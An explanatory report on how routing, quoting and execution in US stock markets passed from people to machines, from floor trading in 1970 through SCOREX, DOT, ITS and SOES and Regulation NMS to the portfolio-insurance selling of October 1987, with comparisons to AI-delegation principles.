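# Automated and High-Frequency Trading: Why Machines Took Over Market Decisions, and What the Failures of 1987, 2010 and 2012 Cost

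## How a trade is made and which decisions people once took

Automated trading uses computer programs to decide where to send an order, what prices to quote, and how to carry out a large purchase or sale in financial markets. Brokers and dealers once made these decisions themselves. Automation began in American stock markets in the late 1960s, spread fastest after 1980, and now accounts for most trading in US shares. Its three most notable failures are the crash of October 1987, the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, and the 45 minutes in 2012 in which the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost enough money to threaten its survival. The usual explanation for the change is that people could not cope with the speed and volume of orders. If so, low stakes had little to do with it, and the markets fit poorly with the view, now common in writing on artificial intelligence (AI), that machines should get the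 low-stakes decisions first.

What the machines took over is easiest to see in a trade from before they arrived.

### A 500-share order in 1970

Suppose a customer in Baltimore wants to buy 500 shares of a stock that trades on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) at about $20. He calls his broker's branch office, which wires the order to New York. *The work of the Stock Exchange*, a decades-old handbook, describes how such an order from Baltimore is handled. A wire operator takes it down, an order clerk records it, and the firm passes it to the exchange floor over a private telephone line.

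A clerk in a booth at the edge of the floor takes an order by telephone and writes it on a paper ticket. A floor broker carries the order to the post, the one spot on the floor where that stock trades. Keith and Grody's *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange* describes who is waiting there: the specialist, the exchange member who runs the trading in that stock and must keep it orderly, and the "crowd", any other brokers who want to trade it.

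The specialist keeps the order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell, ranked by price. In 1970 this was literally a loose-leaf notebook. Wolfson and Russo, in *The Stock Exchange Specialist*, an article of that year by two staff members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, mention that the NYSE was thinking of replacing it with a television-like display. They also give an example in which the best bid is 20 and the best offer 20 3/8 (stock prices then moved in eighths of a dollar). With some invented quantities and further prices around those two, the page for our stock might look like this:

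| Shares buyers want | Price | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| | 20 3/4 | 400 |
| | 20 1/2 | 300 |
| | 20 3/8 | 200 |
| 100 | 20 | |
| 300 | 19 7/8 | |
| 400 | 19 1/2 | |

The gap between 20 and 20 3/8 is the bid-ask spread. If the customer has placed a market order, which is an order to trade at once at the best available price, and the broker takes what is in the book, the customer gets 200 shares at 20 3/8 and the other 300 at 20 1/2. The total is $10,225, or $20.45 a share. The order raises its own price because the book is thin. A thin book lacks what traders call liquidity, which is how much one can trade quickly without moving the price far. With 5,000 shares on offer at 20 3/8, the same order would not have moved the price.

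A good floor broker tries to get a better price than the book offers. Someone in the crowd may sell at 20 1/4. The specialist, who can trade for his own account, may also sell at that price, but Keith and Grody explain that he must then offer a lower price than anyone else willing to sell. At 20 1/4 the customer pays $10,125 and saves $100.

He might instead have placed a limit order, say to buy at 20 or less. Nobody is selling at 20, so the floor broker leaves the order with the specialist, who writes it into the book behind the 100 shares already there. As Keith and Grody explain, a market order fixes when the trade happens but not its price, while a limit order fixes the price and leaves the time open.

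Once the two sides agree, an exchange employee standing within earshot marks the trade on a card and feeds it into an optical reader, and the price goes out on the ticker. The broker walks back to his booth, and word of the trade goes back to Baltimore the way the order came. Both sides then report the trade to a clearing corporation, which compares their accounts and nets what each firm owes. Stock and money change hands five business days after the trade. This paperwork was the worst bottleneck of the period, and the trading volumes of the late 1960s had overwhelmed it.

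The customer probably waited a few minutes for his report. The best evidence is an anecdote from 1982 in the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. Robert Fomon, chairman of the brokerage firm E.F. Hutton, telephoned an order to his own trading department from a New York hotel room. Bill Lupien, who was showing him an electronic trading system called Instinet, bought and sold the same quantity in seconds. Fomon's firm took minutes to call back, and a customer in Baltimore probably got no faster service than the chairman. A wait of fifteen minutes, however, was a failure. Keith and Grody warn that a market order placed at 10:30 and filled at 10:45 could cost a large enterprise millions of dollars.

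### Three decisions

Most of the people in this chain carried messages. Three of them decided something.

The order clerk in New York decided where to send the order, a decision called routing. For 500 shares of an NYSE stock, this took seconds and hardly any thought. But regional exchanges traded many of the same stocks, and so did dealers outside the exchanges, in what brokers called the third market. The choice mattered a good deal to big investors because NYSE members charged fixed commissions. *Mayday at 50* (Parker, 2025) describes institutions sending large blocks of stock to the third market to pay much less.

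The specialist on the NYSE floor decided what prices to quote. Among other jobs, he was a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell and earns the spread for doing so. He had seconds to decide, since the broker was standing in front of him, but he had a lot of discretion. Wolfson and Russo write that with the book at 20 bid and 20 3/8 offered, he might add a quote of his own or stay out. If the lowest offer had been 24, he would have had to step in, but he could still largely choose whether to bid, offer or do both, and at what price. The Los Angeles Times (1986) described the ideal as a market in which each trade came within an eighth or a quarter of a point of the one before. To keep price changes that small, the specialist traded against the short-term trend, selling when others bought and buying when others sold.

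The floor broker decided when to trade and in what pieces, which is called execution. With an order for 500 shares, the broker chose whether to take the current offer or wait a minute for a better one. A pension fund's order to sell 50,000 shares was harder, because showing all of it at the post would have driven the price down before much of it sold. The broker sold such an order in pieces over hours or days, judging from the crowd how much the market could absorb. Today the fund's whole order is called the parent order and the pieces are called child orders. Institutions like the pension fund made up a growing part of the public's share volume on the NYSE, from 31% in 1963 to 57% in 1976, according to Parker.

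Orders for fewer than 100 shares, called odd lots, needed almost no judgment at the exchange and never went to the auction at the post. The SEC's *Special Study of Securities Markets* (1963) describes one clerk sending the slip through a pneumatic tube and a second clerk time-stamping it and putting it on a clip. Special dealers then filled the order at the price of the next regular trade, plus or minus an eighth of a dollar. The exchanges later tried computer routing first on odd lots.

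Algorithmic trading means that a program takes one or more of these three decisions and sends the resulting orders without a person approving each one. High-frequency trading (HFT) is a narrower category with no agreed boundary. It depends on very low latency, the delay between an event in the market and the trader's response reaching the exchange. HFT firms send very many orders and hold what they buy for seconds or less. A program that spends all day selling a pension fund's 50,000 shares is algorithmic trading but not HFT. It would work nearly as well if every message took a tenth of a second longer, while the same delay might put an HFT firm out of business.

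### The stakes-first principle

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a system's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. In this scheme, the stock ticker had automated part of the first function since 1867. Routing, quoting and execution all involve choosing an action, so handing them to machines was a bigger step than replacing a pneumatic tube. To decide how far to automate, Parasuraman and colleagues first consider how well the people who remain in the system will perform, and then the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

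Recent work on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, puts more weight on the consequences of error. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) calls a decision fully delegable when the user's preferences are explicit, the outcome is verifiable and the stakes are low. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) would give agents standing permission for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, and would require tighter, case-by-case permission in fields such as healthcare. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, the AI company Anthropic envisages people extending autonomy to AI over time as trust grows, according to the type of situation and the level of risk.

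The shared idea, which this report calls the stakes-first principle, is that people should first give machines the decisions that are low in stakes, easy to check and easy to reverse. *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI agents, defines stakes as how serious a mistake would be. Tomašev and colleagues use the term verifiability for how difficult and expensive it is to confirm that a result is right. An action is reversible if someone can undo it, such as moving a file to the trash folder instead of deleting it for good.

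*Who Are We Recommending To?* counts reversibility as part of the stakes. MIT CISR, a business research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does much the same when it sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk, because its low-risk decisions are both reversible and of little impact if wrong. Combining the two tests does no harm for many office tasks, but it does for stock orders, where low stakes don't mean that a decision can be reversed.

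Take the customer's 500 shares again. The stakes are low. If a clerk buys them by mistake from the book shown above and sells them straight back into it, he pays $10,225, receives $9,912.50, and is out $312.50 plus commissions. Checking is easy as well, at least for the price, which anyone can compare with the ticker within minutes. (Whether a broker selling 50,000 shares over three days did a good job is much harder to establish, since nobody knows what the price would have done otherwise.)

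The order fails the third test, reversibility, because somebody else now owns the other side of the trade and may already have acted on it. Tomašev and colleagues use a financial trade as their first example of an irreversible task. The clerk can only trade back at the current price. Wall Street had long dealt with this by shifting the loss instead of undoing the trade. Under rules printed in *The work of the Stock Exchange*, a member who carelessly missed a customer's order had to take or supply the stock himself, at the price the customer should have had, and could charge no commission. This is a sensible substitute for reversibility as long as the member can afford the loss.

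### Stakes per order and aggregate stakes

The stakes per order are what one wrong order can cost, here $312.50. The aggregate stakes are what many wrong orders, or many similar ones, can cost together, and they can be enormous even when the stakes per order are trivial.

Repetition is one way a small mistake can become a large loss. A clerk who makes the same $312.50 mistake once a minute has lost $3,125 after ten minutes, by which time somebody has probably noticed. In the same ten minutes, a program with the same fault that sends 100 orders a second across many stocks has sent 60,000 orders and lost $18.75 million. The actual loss would be even larger, because the order books would not refill after every mistake.

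The other way is for several people to send similar orders, which requires no mistake. The buyers in the book above want 800 shares between them. One customer can sell 500 at an average of about $19.83. If a second customer sells 500 a moment later, the first 300 go at 19 1/2 and there is no buyer at any price for the last 200. Both orders are small and correct, and each would pass an individual check.

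AI researchers know about this problem. One reason Anthropic gives for caution is that a model's errors can compound or recur across many conversations. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when everyone delegates to the same few systems, failures become correlated and may cascade. But the three tests, as usually stated, apply to one task at a time. One safeguard that Tomašev and colleagues suggest for agents with little track record, a cap on the value of each transaction, has the same limit and would not have stopped any of the 60,000 orders. They also ask organisations to verify the combined effect of all the permissions they grant, which is closer to what a market needs.

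Even before computers, traders' separate decisions could together affect the whole market. After President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, specialists bought 595,550 more shares than they sold, a balance equal to 20.4% of all their trading, according to figures that Wolfson and Russo take from the SEC's *Special Study*. In the sharp decline of May 28, 1962, the balance was only 206,400 shares, or 6.7%. The *Special Study* found that specialists held back partly because they did not believe the fall was temporary. That was a reasonable decision for each of them to make about his own money, and the study acknowledged that "no one person has the capital to stem a selling wave" of that size.

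## How order routing was automated

Trading on the New York Stock Exchange grew from about 2 million shares a day in 1950 to about 10 million in 1967 and 1968, but its members still did nearly everything on paper. On the exchange-industry website Mondo Visione, a former brokerage back-office manager remembers working 12 to 14 hours a day in those years, weekends included. Many trades came off the floor with a wrong or missing counterparty. Some firms lost control of their records and had to close or merge.

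To give clerks time to catch up, the NYSE closed at 2 pm instead of 3:30 for nine trading days in August 1967, and again from late January to March 1, 1968. Time's *Wall Street* (1968) reported that daily volume then fell by about a quarter, to 9.6 million shares, and that brokers made fewer late deliveries of stock certificates, though worries about the economy and Vietnam also kept investors away. Investors returned in the spring, and volume rose to an average of 14 million shares a day. A later instalment of Time's *Wall Street* reported an estimated $4.5 billion backlog of undelivered stock. From June 12 until the end of the year, the exchange closed on Wednesdays.

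The closings helped little. In *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*, a history published by the company that now settles US stock trades, a veteran of the period complains that they only pushed the volume into the remaining hours. Bill Lupien worked for a specialist on the Pacific Coast Stock Exchange in Los Angeles that autumn. In the SEC Historical Society's *Interview with Bill Lupien* (2017), he recalls that salesmen kept collecting orders on Wednesdays, so a flood of them reached the floor on Thursday morning.

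The industry first spent its money on handling the paperwork that followed a trade. According to DTCC, the NYSE dropped its plans for central computer accounting and moved the staff and funds to a Central Certificate Service, so that firms could transfer shares by bookkeeping entry. Lupien remembers the industry spending about $1.5 billion on its back offices. These changes did not affect who decided where an order went or what price it got.

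In May 1968 a joint team from the NYSE and IBM recommended that specialists and floor brokers move, a few at a time, into offices and trade through computer terminals. The team argued that the manual floor was close to saturation and that terminals were the most practical way to handle growing volume. According to the Mondo Visione account, the exchange's management never showed the report to the board, and when The Wall Street Journal got the story a year later, the exchange dismissed the plan as technicians' dreams. The account is plainly resentful in tone, but it acknowledges that nobody knows whether the plan would have worked.

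### The Pacific Coast exchange starts with odd lots

Lupien drew the opposite conclusion from the crisis. If the back offices could now absorb more trades, the floor would be the next bottleneck, because he and his colleagues still worked with paper and pencil. He also saw a business opportunity, since an automated exchange could offer brokers a service New York could not.

Odd lots, orders for fewer than 100 shares, were the obvious orders to automate first. Lupien was the specialist in IBM, which cost around $700 a share, so few customers could afford 100 shares. Every morning he faced a stack of tickets, some for a single share. Someone had to write a price and a name on each ticket and walk it to the right booth.

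The exchange's new system, SCOREX, went live in 1969 and did this work by reading the ticker. When a broker's office sent in an odd lot, the program waited for the next trade in that stock anywhere in the country. It added an eighth of a dollar to the price for a buyer or subtracted an eighth for a seller (a quarter in IBM), then sent the result to the computer in the broker's office. Dealers had long priced odd lots by much the same rule, so the machine took over arithmetic and legwork but little judgment. Customers who were used to waiting 10 to 20 minutes now got their price at once. Lupien thought the speed mattered for trust as well as convenience, because he estimated that about half of the slow reports had come back with a worse price than the customer expected, and those customers suspected somebody had cheated them.

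The specialists were harder to please, because the program traded with their money. On the first day, the owner of one firm cut the cables at his post with hand shears and said no computer would trade with his money. Lupien offered to give the firm's stocks to other specialists. About ten minutes later, a junior clerk asked whether the exchange could reconnect the cables.

Lupien then raised the size limit in small steps. He argued that automating trades of up to 199 shares took nothing away from a specialist, who already had to trade 100 shares at his quoted price, plus any odd lot attached to them. The limit went to 299, 399, 499 and eventually 1,099 shares, and the other specialists refused to go higher. By then, specialists again had a choice to make about each order. *Automation of Information Dissemination and Trading in U.S. Securities Markets* (Ruder and Adkins, 1989), by the SEC's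 chairman and his special counsel, describes how SCOREX showed each incoming order to the specialist for 15 seconds. He could offer a better price than the best one on display at any exchange. If he did nothing, the program filled the order at that best price, for his account.

Other regional exchanges followed: Philadelphia in 1976 with a limit of 599 shares, the Midwest exchange in 1981 and Boston in 1988. Ruder and Adkins say the regional exchanges led mainly because they had to compete with New York for orders. Fast automatic fills were a good way to attract those orders.

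### New York automates the delivery

The NYSE's Designated Order Turnaround system, or DOT, opened in 1976. A member firm could type a small order into a terminal in its office and send it directly to the specialist's post, without a telephone clerk to take it down or a floor broker to carry it across the room. At first DOT only delivered orders. The specialist still found the other side of the trade in the crowd, in his book or in his own account, and set the price.

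An improved version, SuperDOT, came in 1984 and accepted orders of up to 2,000 shares. It could not cope with the crash of October 1987, but by 1989 it accepted orders of up to 30,099 shares and handled over 70% of the exchange's trading on an average day. Ten years later it handled 90%, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. Between 1982 and 1995 the exchange spent more than $1 billion on screens, telephones and hand-held terminals.

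The NYSE spent this money automating the work around the specialist and left execution decisions to him. William Batten, its chairman, described the exchange's technology in 1980 as "specifically designed to respect the crucial importance of human judgment in making execution decisions". Even in the early 1990s, when computers did most of the processing, the specialist still had to press the button to execute a trade. There were small exceptions by 1989. DOT could fill odd lots automatically, and if a specialist left an order of up to 2,099 shares unanswered for three minutes, the system filled it at his expense, though specialists rarely let that happen.

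Batten's reason has some merit, since a specialist might well find a better price than the one displayed. But the floor brokers, floor traders and specialists also owned the exchange, and they favoured new technology as long as it left existing arrangements in place. The next system is better evidence of whether Batten's reason or the owners' interests mattered more.

### A link that specialists could ignore

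The best price was sometimes on a regional exchange, but by custom these exchanges did not trade outside New York's price range for the day. In 1970 Lupien showed the problem to William McChesney Martin, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve who was writing a report for the NYSE. A broker came to Lupien's post with 1,000 shares of IBM to sell, and Lupien offered 720 1/2 for all of them. IBM's lowest price in New York that day was 721, so the custom ruled out the trade. The broker instead sent 500 shares to New York, where they sold for 718, and Lupien bought the other 500 at the same price. The customer received $718,000 instead of $720,500.

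In 1975 Congress directed the SEC to help establish a national market system that would link the exchanges. Lupien suggested that his exchange meet secretly with the NYSE in Los Angeles before the federal government designed a system for them. After two years of arguments about the rules, the Intermarket Trading System (ITS) began operating in April 1978. A screen showed which exchange had the best quote, and a broker or specialist on one floor could send an order to another. A slow teletype machine printed the order at the other end, where a specialist decided whether to trade.

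In 1979, the president of Merrill Lynch told a congressional committee that the Intermarket Trading System (ITS) was "a communications device, and nothing more". New York specialists often let trades go through at worse prices than the one Lupien was quoting, and some ignored his messages "forever". Lupien kept a numbered list of about ninety of their excuses and answered new ones by number. He thinks he lost $100,000 or $200,000 by keeping his quotes in place to prove the point.

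Lupien says in the interview that the exchanges could have done better at the time. "There's no question we could have done it automated", he says. "But they didn't want to." He is not a neutral witness, since he competed with New York for years and later ran Instinet's marketing drive, and he was speaking almost four decades after the event. But Ruder and Adkins report two facts that support him. The Toronto Stock Exchange had started an automatic trading system in 1977, and the small Cincinnati Stock Exchange opened a fully automated one in 1978, the same year as ITS. Neither proves that the technology could have carried New York's volume, but they show that computers could match buyers with sellers, which New York had declined to try even for small orders.

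### Nasdaq fills small orders by rotation

The over-the-counter market had no trading floor to protect. Its dealers had shown quotes on Nasdaq's screens since 1971, but brokers still had to telephone them to trade. When volume surged in 1982, small routine orders became a burden to the people answering the phones.

Nasdaq automated small orders with the Small Order Execution System, or SOES. The SEC Historical Society dates it to 1984, when it covered 25 stocks and orders of fewer than 1,000 shares; Ruder and Adkins put its start in 1985. SOES found the best quoted price and sent the order to one of the market makers quoting it, rotating among them unless the broker had named one. It then completed the trade and reported it for clearing. Market makers still set their own quotes, and until 1988 they could choose whether to take part.

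Automatic fills on SOES soon cost slow dealers money. After a news announcement, professional traders sent orders against quotes that dealers had not yet had time to update. The dealers, who nicknamed these traders SOES bandits, had to honour the old price.

The five systems divided the work between machine and person like this:

| System | What went in | What the machine decided | What a person still decided | Largest order |
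|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOREX, Pacific Coast, 1969 | Customers' odd lots, later other small orders | The price, by a fixed rule, and the fill | The specialist's quote; later, whether to improve the price | 99 shares at first, later 1,099 |
| DOT, NYSE, 1976 | Small orders from brokers' offices | Nothing beyond delivery to the right post | Price and timing, by the specialist | No figure for 1976 |
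| ITS, 1978 | Orders from one exchange floor to another | Nothing; it displayed the best quote and carried the message | Where to send the order, and whether to accept it | No figure |
| SuperDOT, NYSE, 1984 | Orders from brokers' offices | Nothing beyond delivery at first | Price and timing, by the specialist | 2,000 shares at first, 30,099 by 1989 |
| SOES, Nasdaq, 1984 | Customers' small orders in 25 stocks at first | Which market maker traded, at the best quoted price | The quotes; until 1988, whether to take part | Under 1,000 shares |

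The size limits meant that most of the orders these machines handled were small. Hardly any of the machines routed orders in the sense of choosing a destination. SOES came closest, because it picked a market maker. Otherwise, a person had already chosen the exchange before the machine received the order.

### The order protection rule

Lupien's complaint about ignored quotes was eventually addressed in law, in a form incompatible with how the NYSE floor worked. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules for the national market system. Its Rule 611, the order protection rule, requires exchanges and other trading venues to have procedures reasonably designed to prevent "trade-throughs" (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation*, 2026). A trade-through occurs when someone buys at a price above the lowest offer displayed at the exchanges, or sells below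 the highest bid, without trading against that better quote (Katten, *The SEC Is Through With the Trade-Through Rule*, 2026).

Only automated quotes, which a computer fills immediately without human intervention, have this protection. If a specialist needed 20 seconds to respond, other venues could lawfully trade at worse prices than his, and brokers who wanted a quick and certain fill had reason to go elsewhere. The rule therefore pushed the NYSE toward electronic trading, which the paperwork crisis, the IBM report and the 1975 law had failed to do. The Mondo Visione account, written in 2006 as the exchange was introducing a "Hybrid Market" of floor and electronic trading, says that management acted only once Regulation NMS left it no choice.

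The rule also changed the broker's job. If one exchange offers a stock at $50.00, someone has to deal with that offer before a broker can buy at $50.01 on another. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, quotes the SEC's view that the rule in effect guaranteed "that market participants must connect to" every exchange. US stocks now trade on 17 exchanges and 33 private trading systems, and three more exchanges have been approved. The SEC estimates that a broker connected to every exchange pays about $5.7 million a year for data and connections.

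A clerk could not do this work, because he would have to compare 17 quotes, any of which might change several times while he read them, and then send orders to a few exchanges almost simultaneously. Rule 611 makes an exception for quotes that improved within the last second, but a second was too short to matter on the trading floor of 1970. Brokers therefore had to use a machine or pay another firm to use one.

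On June 11, 2026, the SEC voted unanimously to propose scrapping the rule, Gillison (2026) reported in *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*. The agency's director of trading said in October that a decision was likely in the first quarter of 2027. If the rule were scrapped, venues would no longer have to try to reach every better-priced protected quote, according to Skadden's *A New Era for Equity Market Structure* (2026). Jones Day's *From Rigid Routing to Best Execution* (2026) notes that brokers would still owe their customers best execution, a duty under the brokerage industry's own rules to look for the most favourable terms reasonably available.

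Opponents, including the trading firm Citadel Securities and five senators, say the change would harm investors, and the SEC admits that some orders could get worse prices. The change seems unlikely to return order routing to clerks. Ten of the 17 exchanges each have under 1% of dollar volume, yet the SEC expects only about four small or mid-sized brokers to disconnect from each of five small exchanges. Other brokers would presumably keep their machines and most of their connections, but use the change to skip quotes that aren't worth pursuing.

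### How an order router works

An order router is the program that now makes the order clerk's decision. Designs differ from firm to firm, but the work generally goes like this:

1. The router collects its inputs. From the customer's order it takes the number of shares, whether to buy or sell, the limit price if there is one, and any special instructions. For each venue it needs the best current quote and its size, the fee, the usual delay, and how often recent orders sent there got the price on display.
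2. It ranks the venues, mostly by price after fees. Where two are equal it may prefer the one more likely to fill the order. Under Rule 611 it can't buy at a worse price and leave a better protected quote untouched.
3. It splits the parent order into child orders that match the quantities on offer. Each has its own limit price and usually an instruction to fill at once or cancel. The router can also mark them as intermarket sweep orders. With this mark the broker takes responsibility for sending orders to the better-priced quotes, so the exchange can fill its part without checking the others.
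4. It reads the replies and resends what is left. A venue may fill a child order completely, partly or not at all. The router subtracts the filled shares from the parent order, looks at the new quotes and goes back to the second step, until it has bought everything or nothing remains on offer within the limit.

Without the simple subtraction in the last step, a router will keep sending child orders after its fills have completed the parent order, as Knight Capital's did in 2012.

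No person approves the individual child orders. People set the router's rules beforehand and review its results afterwards, and in between it may handle thousands of orders.

### What a slow router loses

Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares and the router finds offers at three venues. The numbers are invented, the example ignores fees, and delays are in milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

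| Venue | Shares offered | Price | Time for an order to arrive | Price after sellers react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | $20.00 | 0.1 ms | $20.06 |
| B | 300 | $20.01 | 0.3 ms | $20.04 |
| C | 500 | $20.02 | 0.8 ms | $20.05 |

The last column shows the source of the trouble. The sellers at B and C also use computers. When they see someone buy all 400 shares at A, they guess that the buyer wants more and raise their prices. Their new quotes, for the same number of shares as before, reach B 0.3 ms after the trade at A and reach C 0.5 ms after it.

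A good router accounts for the distances by staggering its orders so that they all arrive together. It sends the order for C first, the one for B 0.5 ms later and the one for A 0.2 ms after that. It buys 400 shares at $20.00, 300 at $20.01 and 300 at $20.02, for a total of $20,009. The order is complete just before the sellers raise their prices.

A simpler router sends all three orders at once. The orders for A and B arrive in time. The order for C arrives 0.7 ms after the trade at A, 0.2 ms too late, and comes back unfilled. The router has to buy the last 300 shares at B's new price of $20.04, which brings the total cost to $20,015.

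A slow router sends one order at a time and waits for each reply. It buys 400 shares at A and receives confirmation 0.2 ms after starting. Its next order reaches B at 0.5 ms, 0.1 ms after the price there rose. Of the remaining 600 shares, 300 cost $20.04 each and 300 cost $20.05, so the customer pays $20,027 in total. The delay costs the customer $18, or 1.8 cents a share.

The same thing happened at human speed when Lupien demonstrated Instinet in 1982. He had picked Superior Oil because it traded thinly and its price would move. E.F. Hutton's telephone order for 2,000 shares arrived after his and drove the price up further, which gave him his profit.

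An $18 loss would matter little to the customer who bought 1,000 shares, and he would probably never find out about it, because his report would show three lawful prices. A broker that routed 10,000 such orders a day would cost its customers $180,000 a day.

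## Portfolio insurance, index arbitrage and the crash of 1987

By 1987 large institutions were using DOT, the NYSE's system for small orders, to sell whole portfolios by sending orders in hundreds of stocks at once. On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. On the worst day of the 1929 crash, it had fallen 12.8%.

President Reagan appointed a commission, chaired by Nicholas Brady, to investigate the crash. The Brady report, published in January 1988 (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), attributed a prominent role in the crash to portfolio insurance, a rule for selling stocks or stock futures as prices fall to limit a fund's loss. It described a second strategy, index arbitrage, as the channel through which this selling passed from Chicago's futures market to New York's stock market.

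### How portfolio insurance works

A pension fund that fears a fall in the market can buy a put option, the right to sell at a fixed price on a fixed date. Suppose its stocks trade at 100 and it buys a one-year put at 95. The fund can sell at 95 at the end of the year however far the market falls, and it keeps the gain if the market rises.

Portfolio insurance copies the put without buying one. It follows from the option-pricing formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 that a fund can get the same result by splitting its money between stock and Treasury bills, as long as it keeps adjusting the split. For each share it insures, it should hold the fraction N(d1) of a share, where

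d1 = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ × √T)

Here S is the stock's price, K the floor, r the interest rate, T the time left in years, and σ the volatility, which measures how widely the stock's annual return varies. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns d1 into a number between 0 and 1. This version ignores dividends. A lower price makes d1 smaller, so the fund has to sell as prices fall and buy as they rise.

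If the share price is $100, the floor is $95, volatility is 18%, the interest rate is 6% and one year remains, then d1 is (0.0513 + 0.0762) / 0.18, or about 0.71, and N(d1) is about 0.76. For each insured share, the fund holds $76.06 of stock and $26.72 of Treasury bills. The total of $102.78 equals the share price plus the $2.78 that the put would have cost.

If the price soon falls to 90, d1 drops to about 0.12 and the fraction to about 0.55. The fund must sell 0.21 of a share for every share it insures, more than a quarter of the stock it owns. A fund that insured 10 million shares would have to sell about $190 million of stock.

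The copy works only if the fund can sell as the price falls. Suppose the price drops straight from 100 to 77, roughly the size of the fall on October 19. The fund still owns 0.76 of a share, now worth $58.57, and its Treasury bills. Even if it sells all the stock at once, it has a total of $85.29, which grows to about $90.56 by the end of the year, below the floor of 95. The owner of a real put could still sell at 95, provided whoever sold the put could pay.

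The formula also assumes that the fund's own sales do not affect the market price. This is reasonable for one small fund, but the Brady report estimates that by October 1987 portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of stock, after growing more than fourfold during the year. Some of the insured funds had also bought more stock than they otherwise would have, because they expected to be able to sell it quickly.

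The commission estimated that a typical model required a fund to sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall, close to the 21% in the example. By the close on Friday, October 16, the market had fallen about 10% in three days. If insured portfolios totaled $60 billion, the lower estimate, insurers should already have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly so far, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining stocks on Monday.

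Other traders understood the strategy and could see that the portfolio insurers still had more selling to do. Some sold first, hoping to buy back at a lower price once the insurers had finished.

### From Chicago to New York

Most portfolio insurers sold futures instead of stocks. A future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, is a contract whose value follows the index until a fixed date. Each contract covered $500 times the index, so with the index at 280, selling one reduced a fund's exposure by $140,000. This was quicker and cheaper than selling the stocks, and several large insurers had no authority to trade their clients' shares.

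The futures price normally stays slightly above the index, because a futures buyer earns interest on his cash in the meantime, though he misses the dividends. In mid-October the fair premium was between one and two points. Index arbitrage means buying stocks and selling futures on their index, or the reverse, when the two prices differ by more than this premium.

Suppose the index is at 250, the fair futures price is 251, and heavy selling has pushed the actual price down to 245. An arbitrageur sells the stocks and buys the futures. Since the two prices must meet when the contract expires, he makes six points, or $3,000 a contract before costs, whichever way the market goes. His trades also push the futures price up and stock prices down.

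Together, the two strategies could produce a loop:

1. Stock prices fall, and the insurers' models show that their clients own too much stock.
2. The insurers sell futures in Chicago, and the futures price drops below its fair value.
3. Arbitrageurs buy the futures and send orders to sell stocks through DOT.
4. Specialists in New York lower their prices to find buyers.
5. The insurers put the lower prices into their models, which now require more selling.

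The first three steps are visible in the data for the previous Wednesday. The Dow fell 45 points between 12:15 and 1:15 pm, mainly because portfolio insurers were selling futures, according to the Brady report. Arbitrageurs sold $300 million of stock in that hour, almost a quarter of NYSE volume.

The loop requires no mistake by anyone, only many similar orders at once.

### October 19 by the hour

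The decline had begun with ordinary bad news. On Wednesday, October 14, the government reported a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected, and members of a House committee proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. The Dow had lost more than 250 points by the end of Friday. On Monday, the London market was down 10% by midday, before New York opened.

The table divides the day into five periods, using the commission's figures. Futures traded until 4:15 pm, 15 minutes longer than stocks.

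| Time | Dow at the end | Portfolio insurers | Index arbitrageurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30–10:30 | About 2,150 | Sold almost $400 million of futures in the first half hour | Sold stocks but put off buying futures |
| 10:30–11:40 | About 2,140 | One began selling stock in large baskets | Rushed to buy futures |
| 11:40–2:00 | About 1,950 | Sold $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of stock | Sold stocks and bought futures |
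| 2:00–2:45 | About 2,000 | The basket sales stopped | Many withdrew |
| 2:45 to the close | 1,738 | Sold $660 million of futures | Mostly absent |

Before the opening, DOT held almost $500 million of orders to sell at any price, half of them from index arbitrageurs. Many specialists could not find enough buyers to open their stocks. The published index still used Friday's prices for those stocks, so futures looked much cheaper than they were. Arbitrageurs sold stocks because of this false gap and waited to buy futures, expecting to pay less later. When the stocks finally opened far lower, the gap disappeared. The arbitrageurs then hurried to buy futures, which set off the late-morning rally.

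Other big sellers joined the portfolio insurers that morning. One group of mutual funds sold about $500 million of stock in the first half hour, roughly a quarter of NYSE volume, because its customers wanted their money back and it had to sell at any price.

At about 10:30 one portfolio insurance client switched from selling futures to selling stocks, because futures had become so cheap. By 2:00 it had sent sell orders for thirteen baskets of stock through DOT, each worth almost $100 million, for a total of just under $1.1 billion. The magazine Financial History (2018) identifies the client as General Motors' pension fund, which had $33 billion, and its adviser as Wells Fargo. A regulator recalled a specialist's description of the orders: "Boom, another sell order, then boom, another sell order, like it would never stop."

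In *Testimony of David S. Ruder* (1988), the SEC's chairman told Congress that portfolio insurers and index arbitrageurs together made up more than 40% of the volume in S&P 500 stocks between 1:00 and 2:00 pm. Their share exceeded 60% in three separate ten-minute periods. Ruder unintentionally made that hour worse when a newswire quoted him at about 1:00 as saying that a very temporary trading halt was possible. The SEC soon denied that it was discussing a halt, but anyone who feared being unable to sell during one had a reason to sell at once.

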